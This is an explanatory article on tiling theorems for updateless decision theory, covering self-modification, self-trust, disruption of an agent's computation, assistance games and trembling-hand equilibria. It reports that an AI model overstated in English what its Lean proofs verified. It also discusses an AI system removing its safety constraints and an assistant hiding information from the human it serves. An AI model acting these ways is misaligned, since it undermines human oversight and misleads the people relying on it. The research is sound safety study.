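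An agent using UDT 1.0 evaluates each press separately. If it thinks its other press is green with probability q, then green has an expected value of 10q dollars and red has 5(1 − q). If q is below one third, red is better, so the agent presses red both times and gets 5 dollars. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green both times, which gets it 10 dollars.

The agent goes wrong only because it can tell the two choices apart. If nobody told it which choice it was facing, it would have one observation and one action to choose, and UDT 1.0 would pick green.

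### Self-modifying actions

To study whether a UDT agent would change its later decisions, Demski and colleagues mark some of its actions as self-modifying. Each of these actions forces the agent to respond in certain ways to other observations. Each also has a harmless version that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, or pretend to so well that no observer could tell the difference.

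The van's program could face a similar choice. Today it can drive north, drive south, or drive south while rewriting its code so that it accepts the first contract tomorrow. In the harmless version of the third action, the program drives south and carries out the steps of a rewrite, but leaves its code unchanged.

Every policy has an effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. We find it by replacing a self-modifying action with its harmless version, and replacing the responses it would have changed with the responses it forces. We repeat this until no self-modifying actions remain. If the van's policy is to drive south and rewrite the code today, and to accept the second contract tomorrow, then its effective policy is to drive south and pretend to rewrite the code today, and to accept the first contract tomorrow.

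This procedure must finish and give the same result whatever the order of the replacements. The model therefore excludes endless loops of modifications and conflicting modifications to the same response. It also excludes actions whose modifications depend on the current policy.

### Theorem 1: UDT 1.1

No tiling theorem can hold in every environment, because an environment could punish agents that tile. Demski and colleagues therefore need a fairness assumption, under which outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on how it reasons. For example, a fair environment can punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python.

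The first version of the assumption, Policy Fairness, is that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The first theorem follows almost immediately.

**Theorem 1.** Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

The effective policy of any self-modifying policy contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy and, by Policy Fairness, the same expected utility. This means the agent can do equally well without modifying itself.

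Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result because it involves hardly any trust. UDT 1.1 settles every response in a single calculation, so the agent has no later decisions to trust. As McAllister notes, an agent that remembers its best policy never has to calculate expected utilities again. No powerful agent could work this way in practice, because it would have to choose a response in advance to every situation it might meet. The theorem also does not satisfy the Vingean principle, which requires a trustor that cannot predict the trustee's particular actions.

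### A case that fairness excludes

Policy Fairness is a stronger assumption than the C++ example suggests. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who each build a successor. Each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build a program that never pays, or an updateless program that decides according to her prior. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build an updateless program, and she is almost certain that it would make the same choice as her own updateless program. But she doesn't treat her choice of successor as evidence about what Bob or his successor will do.

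Alice's updateless program would pay. Under her prior, its paying is evidence that Bob's updateless program pays too, so paying is worth −1 + ½ × 10 = 4 dollars, while refusing is worth about nothing. But Alice can foresee that Bob's updateless program, if he builds one, will pay for the same reason, which is worth 5 dollars to her on average whichever successor she builds. She therefore builds the program that never pays and saves a dollar. If Bob reasons the same way, neither gets anything, whereas two updateless programs would have earned 9 dollars each.

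Policy Fairness rules this case out. Alice could build a successor that has to refuse, or an updateless successor that chooses to refuse. Both behave the same way outwardly, so Policy Fairness requires their expected utilities to be equal. But Alice expects 5 dollars from the first and about nothing from the second, because a refusal by her updateless program would be evidence that Bob's program also refuses.

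In the discussion of an earlier post, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a reader used this argument to predict that UDT would not tile. Demski replied that the question is under what conditions a theory tiles, not whether it does. He regarded the difference between forcing an action early and choosing it later as a difference in how the agent reasons, and a fairness assumption is supposed to exclude such differences.

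The reader accepted that the assumption would defeat the counterexample, but doubted that it holds in practice. A person deciding whether to program an AI to take some action is probably correlated mostly with other people and other evolved species, whereas a superintelligence making the same decision a thousand years later is probably correlated mostly with other superintelligences. Demski treats such assumptions as sanity checks. He wants a decision theory to tile when they hold, and would be content if it chose its successor reasonably when they don't.

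### Theorem 2: UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better, because it considers each response separately and can be uncertain about the others. But an agent stuck on the red button has a good reason to modify itself, either to force its other press to be green or to become a UDT 1.1 agent. Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 must exclude such cases.

Demski and colleagues first do this with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then after every observation the agent must judge that policy's action to be at least as good as its own. The agent that presses red twice violates this, because pressing green twice is better overall but the agent judges each green press, taken alone, to be worse than red.

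**Theorem 2.** If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never ranks a self-modifying action strictly above every ordinary one.

Suppose that after some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. Its actual policy then includes that action. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy is exactly as good as the actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the agent must therefore judge the effective policy's action after this observation to be at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy contains only ordinary actions, so this judgement contradicts the strict preference.

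Demski and colleagues call this result better than Theorem 1 but still not very satisfying. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable. The proof does not refer to how the agent makes its decisions.

### Theorem 3: reasoning about one's own procedure

The third theorem replaces Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination with five narrower assumptions. They are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose that the van's program gives these expected utilities to each combination of today's route and tomorrow's contract:

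| | First contract | Second contract |
|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | 10 |
| South | 6 | 7 |

The best pair of actions is to drive north and accept the second contract. The program can also drive south and modify itself so that it must accept the first contract.

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, which belongs to a different observation. The response it forces cannot itself be self-modifying.
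- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless version, given that the agent will make the forced response anyway. Driving south and forcing the first contract is therefore worth 6.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Suppose today's program knows only that tomorrow it will take "the contract that belongs to the best pair", and not which contract that is. Its best route must still be worth at least as much as the best pair, which is 10 here.
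- **Action Coordination.** The program is certain that the contract with the highest expected utility, considered on its own, is also the contract that belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The program is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 in every decision. It need not know what UDT 1.0 will recommend.

**Theorem 3.** Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

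The proof starts from the self-modifying action and moves step by step to an ordinary one, without ever losing value.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, driving south and forcing the first contract is worth as much as the pair "south, first contract", which is 6.
2. If the first contract is fixed, the best route is at least as good as south. North with the first contract is worth 8.
3. If the program may vary the contract as well, the best pair is at least as good as that. It is worth 10.
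4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, some ordinary route is worth at least 10 given only that tomorrow's program takes the contract from the best pair.
5. By Action Coordination, this contract is the one with the highest expected utility on its own, which is the one UDT 1.0 selects.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, today's program already knows that tomorrow's program will select a contract in this way. The condition tells it nothing new, so the route is worth at least 10 without it.

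The best ordinary route is therefore worth at least 10, while the self-modification is worth 6. The argument works for any self-modifying action and any table that meets the assumptions.

Demski and colleagues prefer this theorem because the agent now has a reason to trust itself. It knows which rule its later decisions follow and concludes that the rule will do at least as well as any response the agent could force. It does not need to know which actions the rule will select, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally.

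The button problem is still excluded because it violates Action Coordination. If the agent's prior favours red, its best single press is red, but its best pair of presses is green twice.

An appendix gives an earlier version of Theorem 3 with a stricter coordination assumption, under which learning one response never changes which other response is best. If the first contract were worth 7 after driving south and the second only 6, the best contract would depend on the route, and the earlier version would not apply. Theorem 3 could still apply, as long as the second contract was better overall. The stricter assumption allows a stronger conclusion, that no self-modifying action is better than its own harmless version.

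### Faith in Joint Argmax

Most of the work in Theorem 3 is done by step 4. Writing r for the route and c for the contract, the assumption behind it is that

max over r of E(u | r, and c is the contract in the best pair) ≥ max over r and c of E(u | r, c).

This is trivial for an agent that has worked everything out, because the contract in the best pair is the second one and so both sides equal 10. A bounded agent may not have compared all the pairs. Suppose the program values north with the second contract at 10, but without that comparison values north with "whichever contract is in the best pair" at only 9. If it can drive north while forcing the second contract, it will modify itself to do so, because it underestimates its own later choice and expects to gain 1.

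The assumption excludes such underestimates. The program may not know which contract it will choose, but its estimate of that contract's value must be either correct or too high. Demski and colleagues compare this to a chess player who knows how good their next move will be before knowing what the move is. They call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The trustor does not have to predict the trustee's action, but it has to estimate the action's value as well as if it had predicted the action.

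Faith in Joint Argmax resembles trust as deference, which Dorst and colleagues derived from Total Trust. But the trustee in their model can have better information than the trustor, which gives the trustor a reason to delegate. In Theorem 3, both decisions use the same prior, so tomorrow's program has no extra information to offset today's doubts about its own calculations. Demski and colleagues assume that those doubts never lower the estimate.

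*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the theorem, weakens the assumption by letting the left side of the inequality fall short by at most ε. No self-modifying action can then beat the best ordinary action by more than ε, because the later steps in the proof don't enlarge the error. In the example, ε is 1, which is exactly what the program gains by forcing the second contract.

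The follow-up also argues that, under further conditions, the average shortfall tends to zero if an agent repeatedly faces the same decision and tracks its rewards. For instance, the agent might have to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. An agent that makes a decision only once cannot do this.

Another weakness is that several of the assumptions place one expectation inside another. The program has to estimate the value of an action that it describes using its own estimates, so its prior must assign probabilities to facts about that same prior. Paul Christiano and others found a way to do this without contradiction in 2013, but no real computer could carry it out. Demski and colleagues regard both weaknesses as problems of computational uncertainty, and end with conjectures about how to treat it.

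### Four uses

Demski and colleagues hope later versions of these theorems will apply to all four relations they list, from an AI system's trust in its later self to trust between agents in general.

If an AI system would remove its safety constraints when given the chance, its designers have to make sure that it never gets the chance. *Seeking Collaborators* compares this to fighting the system, and recommends safeguards that the system itself would preserve, even if nobody plans to allow self-modification.

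Tiling can test the rationality of agents in general because a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum on the table. Once the prediction is made, taking both sums causes the agent to have more money, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. But before the prediction, the same theory recommends becoming an agent that leaves the smaller sum.

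When a person trusts an AI system, the question is whether people would have reason to wish the system had been built differently. In the reverse case, where the AI system trusts people, it should not want to prevent anyone from altering it or shutting it down, encourage them to do so, or manipulate them in any other way. AI safety researchers call this property corrigibility.

The theorems best fit an AI system that trusts its later self, because they assume that the trustor and the trustee have the same prior and the same utility function. That is plausible for one program at two different times, but not for a person and a machine. According to the MATS mentor profile *Abram Demski*, Demski studies self-trust first because it is the simpler case, and he aims to clarify when people can justifiably trust AI. But *Seeking Collaborators* concedes that even a complete solution to tiling under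 computational uncertainty might reveal little about that question.

### Ties, missing modifications and certainty

The three theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification. Driving north is worth 10 whether the program forces the second contract or leaves tomorrow's decision alone, so the theorems do not determine which of the two it will choose. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier post about expected-utility maximisers, stipulates that the agent breaks such ties in favour of its present way of deciding.

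Even a small advantage would break such a tie. Halpern and colleagues, for instance, let an agent's utility depend on how long its computations take. The van's program might then save time by fixing tomorrow's answer today, which would give it a reason to modify itself. The fairness assumptions exclude this case because they let utility depend only on effective behaviour, so they leave out one of the standard ways of modelling a bounded agent.

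Theorem 3 also covers only a narrow kind of self-modification, in which an action fixes one response to one observation. *Probabilistic Tiling* describes a different kind. An agent will be rewarded for performing a certain dance but is unsure of the steps, and it can hand control to a program that knows them. The environment is fair, since the reward depends only on the movements, yet the agent has a good reason to hand over control. It would lose that reason if it could work out the program's next movement and copy it, and the post has to assume that the agent can always do this. Demski and colleagues don't need this assumption, because their self-modifying actions force specific responses that the agent could also have chosen itself.

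They expect future theorems can allow many more modifications, but probably not all of them. An agent that learns from experience can never find out whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences.

An agent that leaves its later decisions alone may also preserve its mistakes. UDT judges every decision by the same prior, even if that prior is poor. One reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argued that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning means eventually acting on something other than the prior. The post describes a case in which people have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. If an AI system could find out which candidate was correct, they would want it to update on the answer. For repeated muggings, Demski suggests a compromise in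 which the agent pays only some of the time. Another reader replied that this does not remove the conflict, since the agent must still choose in each case whether to update.

Finally, every modification in these theorems works with certainty, and no other action interferes with a later decision. The robot never makes a mistake while soldering, and hitting a pothole cannot stop the van's program from doing tomorrow's calculation.

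## What changes when any action may disrupt the agent's own computation?

Theorem 3 assumes an agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 in every decision. If a pothole can damage the van's computer, the program running today cannot be certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 tomorrow. Demski and colleagues are not convinced that it is best to treat self-modification as certain to work. They leave hardware out of their description of an agent, as long as the hardware runs the software faithfully.

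Demski and colleagues also simplify by listing in advance the responses that each self-modifying action forces. They suggest that a more realistic model would derive this list from what the action does. Nobody would then have to decide beforehand whether driving down a rough road counts as a self-modification. The program would assess how the road might affect the computer, just as it does for the tyres.

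Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), assumes that every action has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski published it through ILIAD, an AI alignment conference, and calls it an incremental improvement on the earlier work. His public summary gives this central assumption but no theorems. The calculations below illustrate the assumption with the van's program and are not results from the paper.

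### The price of a risky route

Suppose that the fast route is worth 15 and the slow route 10. Tomorrow's contract decision is worth 100 on average if the computation runs, and D if something disrupts it. For a route with value v and disruption probability p, the total expected utility is

v + (1 − p) × 100 + p × D = v + 100 − p × (100 − D).

The last term is the expected loss from disruption.

If both routes have the same disruption probability, the program should take the fast one. With D = 0 and a 30% chance of disruption on each route, the fast route gives 85 and the slow one 80. The difference is 5 for any shared probability and any value of D, because the expected loss is the same on both routes. The program should therefore choose the same route as it would with no risk of disruption, even if it assigns probability 1 to its computer failing tonight.

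A risk that only the fast route carries does affect the choice. With D = 0, the fast route gives 115 − 100p and the slow route gives 110, so the slow route is better once p exceeds 0.05. If both routes carry risk, only the difference between the two risks affects the choice. For example, with a 6% risk on the fast route and a 2% risk on the slow one, the routes give 109 and 108, so the program should still take the fast route.

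The tolerable difference in risk is 5/(100 − D), so it depends heavily on what happens after a disruption:

| Value of tomorrow's decision after a disruption (D) | Extra risk at which the two routes are equally good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 80 | 25% |
| 90 | 50% |

If D is above 95, the program should take the fast route even if that route is certain to disrupt the computation and the slow one is certain not to.

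These figures assume that disruptions are no more likely on important days than on others. Suppose the contract decision is worth 400 on one day in four and nothing on the rest, so that it still averages 100. The fast route disrupts the computation 4% of the time overall, but only on the important days, perhaps because the same storms that make the contracts valuable also flood the road. The expected loss is then 0.04 × 400 = 16 instead of 4. This reduces the value of the fast route to 99, so the slow route is better even though 4% is below the threshold in the table.

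The acceptable risk also depends on how long the damage lasts. If a broken computer stays broken and would otherwise have made ten decisions worth 100 each, the program should accept at most a 0.5% extra risk of breaking it to gain 5 today.

Demski and colleagues similarly divide expected utility into branches, weighting the value of each possible observation by its probability given what the agent does. In their analysis, UDT behaves as if it had updated on an observation when its response barely affects the branches' probabilities or the value of the other branches. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* keeps the independence of branch probabilities as an axiom, but allows dropping it for agents that are only as good as their limited computation permits. The van's problem does not fit such an axiom if "the computation ran" and "the computation failed" count as branches,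 because today's route changes their probabilities.

### When the agent welcomes disruption

Now suppose D = 120, so tomorrow's decision turns out better if the computation fails. The expected loss becomes an expected gain of 20p. If only the fast route carries a risk, the program takes that route, and a higher risk would raise its expected payoff. If only the slow route carries a risk, that route gives 110 + 20p, compared with 115 for the fast one, so the program takes the slow route when p is above 0.25. It gives up 5 today for a chance that its later self will not decide, which means it does not trust its later self.

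A disruption might be worth 120 because a manager who knows the clients makes the choice whenever the computer fails. In that case the later program could do as well by phoning the manager. Today's program has a reason to prefer a breakdown only if the later program cannot phone the manager, or would fail to do so when it should.

Alternatively, a damaged computer might always accept the first contract, and today's program might value that contract at 120. But tomorrow's program could also accept the first contract, so today's program would be valuing its later choice at 100 even though it values an available option at 120. The assumptions of Theorem 3 rule this out, because Faith in Joint Argmax and Action Coordination together prevent an agent from valuing its later choice below an option that it could force.

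Distrust can also persist when both programs reason correctly about each other. Suppose today's program can prepare data for tomorrow's calculation, but doing so reduces the total payoff by 5. Tomorrow's program must choose, before it can check whether the data is there, between running the calculation, which is worth 100 with the data and nothing without it, and accepting a default contract worth 60. If today's program prepares the data and tomorrow's program runs the calculation, the total is 95. If each expects the other not to cooperate, today's program doesn't prepare the data, tomorrow's program accepts the default, and the total is 60. Neither can improve on this alone, because preparing data that nobody uses gives 55 and running the calculation without data gives 0.

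In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* defines a version of this for the successive instances of one agent, and gives an example in which the instances keep punishing one another even though this harms them. The post conjectures that agents that act consistently over time can be seen as sharing an identity. This identity replaces the usual assumption that all players are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on. If the van's two programs shared such an identity, each could expect the other to do its part.

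### Choosing the result of a disruption

Deliberate self-modification fits the same formula. It is a disruption with probability 1 whose result the agent chooses.

Suppose one of tomorrow's two contracts is worth 110 and the other 10. Today's program has no time to compare them and considers each equally likely to be the better one. Tomorrow's calculation will pick the better contract nine times in ten, so its choice is worth 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 10 = 100. If today's program writes "accept the first contract" into its code, D is the value of that fixed answer, 60. Taking the fast route and rewriting the code gives 75, while taking the slow route and leaving the code alone gives 110.

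For a given route, the program would gain from the rewrite only if some fixed answer were worth more than 100. This comparison defines trust as deference, so the program can trust its later self while estimating that its later self will be wrong one time in ten.

A milder change would leave the calculation unchanged and specify only what happens if it fails. Suppose a failure would otherwise make the firm miss the deadline, so D = 0. Today's program can add an instruction to accept the first contract if no answer has arrived by noon. This raises D to 60, and the acceptable extra risk on the fast route from 5% to 12.5%, without changing any answer that arrives in time. The instruction is worth adding even if today's program fully trusts tomorrow's calculation.

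Real attempts at self-modification can go wrong. Suppose the program does distrust its later self, because a successful rewrite would raise the value of tomorrow's decision from 100 to 120. The rewrite succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise ruins the computer, leaving a value of 0. Attempting it therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 120 = 96, which is less than 100, so the program leaves its code alone. It would attempt the rewrite if the chance of success were above five in six.

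An agent may therefore leave its later decisions alone only because its tools for changing them are poor. If someone gave the van's program a more reliable way to edit its code, the program would start using it, even though its assessment of its later self had not changed. An observer who had watched it run for months without altering itself could easily have concluded that it never would. The definition of trust as non-modification allows for this by referring to a stated set of possible changes, so a result about clumsy changes may not hold for precise ones.

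Protecting a computation is also valuable only if its result can't be obtained now. *Seeking Collaborators* discusses reflective oracles, which are theoretical devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. With one, today's program could look up which contract tomorrow's calculation will pick and write that answer into its code. The fixed answer would be worth 100 even if the computer then broke down. *Seeking Collaborators* concludes that tiling results based on these oracles would not meet the Vingean requirement, and adds that such computation does not appear feasible in our universe.

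### Trust when no action is perfectly safe

Random disruption is a problem for defining trust as non-modification. Suppose the fast route has a 3% chance of disrupting the computation, with D = 0, and the slow route has none. The fast route gives 112 and the slow route gives 110. The program prefers an action that may change its later decision, so the definition, taken literally, implies distrust. But the program chooses the fast route for its speed, and would give something up to have the potholes filled.

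If every action might disrupt the agent's computation, the definition has nothing to compare. Even if a van stays parked, a thief could steal its computer, so no action is certain to leave tomorrow's decision unaffected.

One solution is to compare actions that differ only in their disruption probability. Suppose that two actions have the same immediate value and the same D, but their disruption probabilities are p and a smaller number q. The safer action is then better by

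(p − q) × (100 − D).

This is positive if D is below 100, zero if D is 100, and negative if D is above 100. An agent therefore never strictly prefers the riskier action if it expects its later computation to do at least as well as a disruption would. If D = 120, the agent prefers the riskier action.

The theorems of Demski and colleagues use harmless versions of self-modifying actions for the same purpose. A robot that really rewires itself has a disruption probability of 1, while one that only pretends to has a probability of 0. The fairness assumptions ensure that any difference in value between the two comes from the changed response. Actions that risk accidental disruption often have no such harmless version. If no smooth road is as short as the rough one, for example, the program can only weigh speed against risk.

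This comparison also makes trust a matter of degree. With D = 0, the van's program would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to remove one percentage point of risk. With D = 90 it would give up only 0.1, and with D = 120 it would give up 0.2 to add a percentage point. These amounts measure the value to the program of having its later computation run, not the quality of that computation. A program might give up very little to protect an excellent calculation if a competent manager could take over.

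### Informing a computation and overriding it

An agent can influence its later decision without replacing it. It can inform the computation that makes the decision by changing the computation's inputs, rather than override it by fixing the answer.

Suppose that today's program finds the amount of a bridge toll. In four cases out of five, tomorrow's calculation can identify the better contract from the contracts' terms alone. In the remaining case, the better choice depends on the toll, and without it the calculation has to guess, so overall it picks the better contract nine times in ten. With the toll, it would always pick the better contract, and its choice would be worth 110.

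Today's program could also use the toll to choose a contract itself. It would be right in the one case out of five where the toll determines the right contract, and half the time in the rest, or 60% of the time overall. Choosing this way is worth 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 10 = 70, which is 30 less than leaving the decision alone, whereas sending the toll as a message to tomorrow's program is worth 10.

Whether a message informs a program's computation or overrides it depends on how the program uses the message, not on the wording. If today's program leaves the note "accept the first contract", tomorrow's program might treat the note as evidence that the toll favours the first contract, and weigh it against the rest of its calculation. It might also obey the note without calculating anything, in which case the note overrides the computation.

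Sending a message may itself cause a disruption. Suppose that writing the toll into memory has a probability q of corrupting the file that tomorrow's calculation needs. Sending the message is worth (1 − q) × 110 + q × D, compared with 100 for saying nothing. With D = 0, the break-even probability is 10/110, or about 9.1%. If the program has left an instruction to accept the first contract after a failure, D is 60 and the break-even probability rises to 20%. In general, a message that would raise the value of a working calculation from 100 to 100 + g is worth sending if

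q < g / (100 + g − D).

The condition does not depend on the route. A rough road lowers the chance that tomorrow's calculation will run by the same proportion whether or not the program sends the message. This holds as long as the two risks are independent and every failure leaves the same D. The message does slightly affect the choice of route. If it carries no risk and D = 0, it raises the value of a working calculation to 110, so the program should accept an extra risk of only 4.5% on the fast road instead of 5%.

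A message that shortens a computation, like half of the safe combination in the example from Halpern and colleagues, can also make the computation more likely to finish. Suppose that tomorrow's calculation takes ten hours and has a 1% chance of failing in each hour, so it finishes with a probability of about 90.4%. A hint that halves the running time raises this to about 95.1%. If D = 0, the hint is worth about 4.7, even if the calculation would have reached the same answer without it.

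When there is no risk of disruption, free information cannot make a single agent worse off on average if it updates correctly and nobody else reacts to what it knows. The agent can ignore the information and take the action it would have taken without it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) extends this classic result to cooperating agents. In these games, an AI assistant helps a human whose preferences it does not fully know, and both may have only partial observations. The paper examines when the assistant would have a reason to interfere with what the human sees.

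One reason for an assistant to block information is to find out what the human wants. Suppose a person always orders the cheaper of two meals when they can see the prices. An assistant that hides the prices can learn which meal the person likes better and use this knowledge later. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* shows that an assistant may need to interfere in this way if the human considers only immediate outcomes. The incentive disappears if the human plays optimally or has a channel for telling the assistant about their preferences.

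An assistant can also have a reason to interfere if the human makes mistakes. The paper uses the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. In a common version, the probability of picking the better of two options is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is how much better it appears to be. Suppose the first of two contracts is always better, by 1 on half of all days and by 9 on the rest. A manager who knows each day's difference picks the wrong contract about 27% of the time on the close days and almost never on the others, and loses about 0.13 on average. A manager who knows only that the average difference is 5 picks the wrong one less than 1% of the time and loses about 0.03. The assistant therefore does better by hiding the exact difference.

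This assistant leaves the choice to the manager but does not trust the manager with the facts. Whether it counts as trusting the manager under the non-modification definition depends on whether the stated set of changes includes changes to what the manager observes. A set that contains only forced responses would miss this kind of influence.

Information can also harm an agent when someone else predicts how the agent will respond to it. Suppose a client will offer the firm a good contract only if the van's program would not raise its price after learning that the client is desperate. A program that updates and then does whatever is best would raise the price. Before the news arrives, that program therefore has a reason to block it, perhaps by taking a road with no phone signal. An updateless program can receive the news and still keep its price the same.

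A commenter on *updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes the same argument in general terms. An updateless agent never has to remain ignorant, because it can learn anything and still respond as its past self would have wanted. The post's author agrees that updateless agents can learn, and adds that such an agent may well decide to make a later action depend on later information. But the commenter's argument assumes that receiving a message doesn't harm the agent's reasoning. If the message might corrupt a later calculation, even an updateless program may do better without it.

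### Estimating the disruption probability

All of these results depend on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. Take the original two routes, with D = 0 and no risk on the slow road. If the program estimates a 3% risk on the fast road and the true risk is 20%, it takes the fast road, which is worth 95, or 15 less than the slow road. If it estimates 20% and the true risk is 3%, it takes the slow road, which is worth 2 less than the fast road.

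Overestimating the risk is the smaller mistake, but it can last longer, because the program then never drives on the fast road and never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. A program that underestimates the risk will soon record how often its computer fails, unless those failures also erase its memory of them. In that case its estimate might stay too low, because it has records only of the trips that went well.

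Past frequencies are also a poor guide when an intelligent agent causes the disruptions. According to Demski's MATS profile, intelligent agents can cancel out otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. A road may have damaged one computer in a hundred for years, but that record would mean little if a rival firm began paying depot technicians to reset the van's computer on days with important contracts.

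Demski's more recent work approaches trust through deference. In *what comes with cheap math* (2026), he describes a project with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors. They translate the results of Dorst and colleagues to this setting and use them to test whether an agent is trustworthy. Berns focuses on proposals that fail the test, and Demski on those that pass. They aim to model both human intellectual progress and the improvement of AI systems as logical induction, and to ask when people could justifiably trust such a system.

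Most of the mathematics comes from Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Demski asked to verify everything in the proof-checking language Lean. Several times he found large gaps between the model's English claims and what it had verified, and he expects more. He also warns that Lean cannot distinguish a good model of the world from a bad one. For the van's program, a proof checker could confirm that the slow route is better when the risk exceeds 5%, but not that the road's risk is that high.

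Demski notes that the new project's agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and that its model leaves out updatelessness, so it does not directly extend the earlier tiling theorems. The model also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, such as when today's program expects tomorrow's calculation to fail and therefore does not prepare the data that calculation needs.

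## How do other models treat actions that are altered, interrupted or fatal?

In Demski's disruption model, an agent estimates how likely each action is to spoil a later computation. Older models also allow for faults, but the faults are of other kinds. A fault may change a single action, so that the van turns left when its program chose right. It may distort what the agent learns, as might happen when a person takes over the steering, or it may end the agent, as when a crash destroys the computer. The probability of a fault may also come from an outside analyst, an engineer or the environment rather than from the agent's own estimate.

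### Trembling hands

Some Nash equilibria include a choice that is harmless only if another player never makes a certain move. *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) rules out such choices by assuming that a player's hand may tremble, so every action has at least a small chance of happening by mistake.

A game in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2000) shows the effect. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

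| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 always does better with L. Player 1 then gets 2 from either row, so (T, L) and (B, L) are both Nash equilibria. If player 2 plays R by mistake with probability ε, T still gives player 1 a payoff of 2, but B gives only 2(1 − ε). T is better for any ε > 0, so allowing for mistakes rules out (B, L).

Selten considered versions of a game in which players must choose every action with at least some minimum probability, and let these minimums shrink to zero. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these versions for at least one way of shrinking the minimums. Selten proved that every finite game has a perfect equilibrium if the players never forget what they knew or did.

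Selten's earlier concept, subgame perfection, was meant to exclude unreasonable plans for parts of a game that nobody expects to reach, but it excluded only some of them. With trembles, play reaches every part of the game with some probability. He also recommended writing a game in "agent normal form", which treats each decision point as a separate agent with the same payoffs as the player. These agents resemble the agent-moments of Demski and colleagues, and each can tremble independently of the others.

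A player may therefore have reason to distrust their own later choices. Suppose one of tomorrow's contracts is worth 10 and the other nothing, and the van's program must decide today whether it or a manager will choose between them. If both may slip, the program should give the decision to whichever slips less often. This can mean playing a weakly dominated strategy, one for which some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Here, keeping the decision and picking the better contract is never worse than handing the decision to the manager, and it is better if the manager slips.

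*Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) notes that Selten's equilibria avoid weakly dominated strategies when players choose complete strategies at the outset, but not always when they choose move by move. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for other players' future mistakes but not for their own. Under this rule, the program would keep the decision even if it slipped far more often than the manager. The rule assumes trust in one's later self rather than deriving it.

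The conclusion can also depend on which mistakes are more likely. Van Damme and Weibull add a third option, M, for player 2 to the same game. If player 2 chooses M, player 1 gets 0 from T and 2 from B, while player 2 gets 1 either way.

Player 2 should still choose L. T is now safer for player 1 if player 2 is more likely to slip to R than to M, and B is safer if M is more likely. Selten's definition allows either assumption, so (T, L) and (B, L) are both perfect. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, assumed instead that players are much less likely to make mistakes that lower their payoff more. Slipping to M lowers player 2's payoff by only 1, while slipping to R lowers it by 2, so M is the more likely slip and player 1 should choose B.

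In van Damme and Weibull's own model, players choose how much effort to put into avoiding mistakes, but no amount of effort prevents them completely. The model can allow behaviour that Selten's definition excludes. In the first game, B harms player 1 only when player 2 makes a mistake. As mistakes become easier to avoid, player 2 makes fewer of them, which also gives player 1 less reason to be careful. Player 1 therefore still plays B some of the time, even in the limit.

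A similar issue arises in models where a population gradually learns to play a game and its members occasionally change their behaviour at random. In some of these models, very rare random changes seemed to determine which of two equilibria the population would reach. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that either equilibrium could result if the changes became rare faster in some situations than in others. Van Damme and Weibull partly restored the original result with a model in which, under certain conditions, mistakes become rare at the same rate in every situation.

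### Actions that someone overrides

Unlike a player with a trembling hand, who knows the rules of the game, a reinforcement learning agent has to learn from rewards which actions work. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this model to cases where the action executed may differ from the one the agent chose.

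In a modified-action Markov decision process, P(a | π, s) is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent has policy π. A supervisor, a safety rule or a worn motor may modify the action. With no modification, P(a | π, s) is the probability that the policy gives to a. Since P can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects an agent's neural network before allowing it to proceed.

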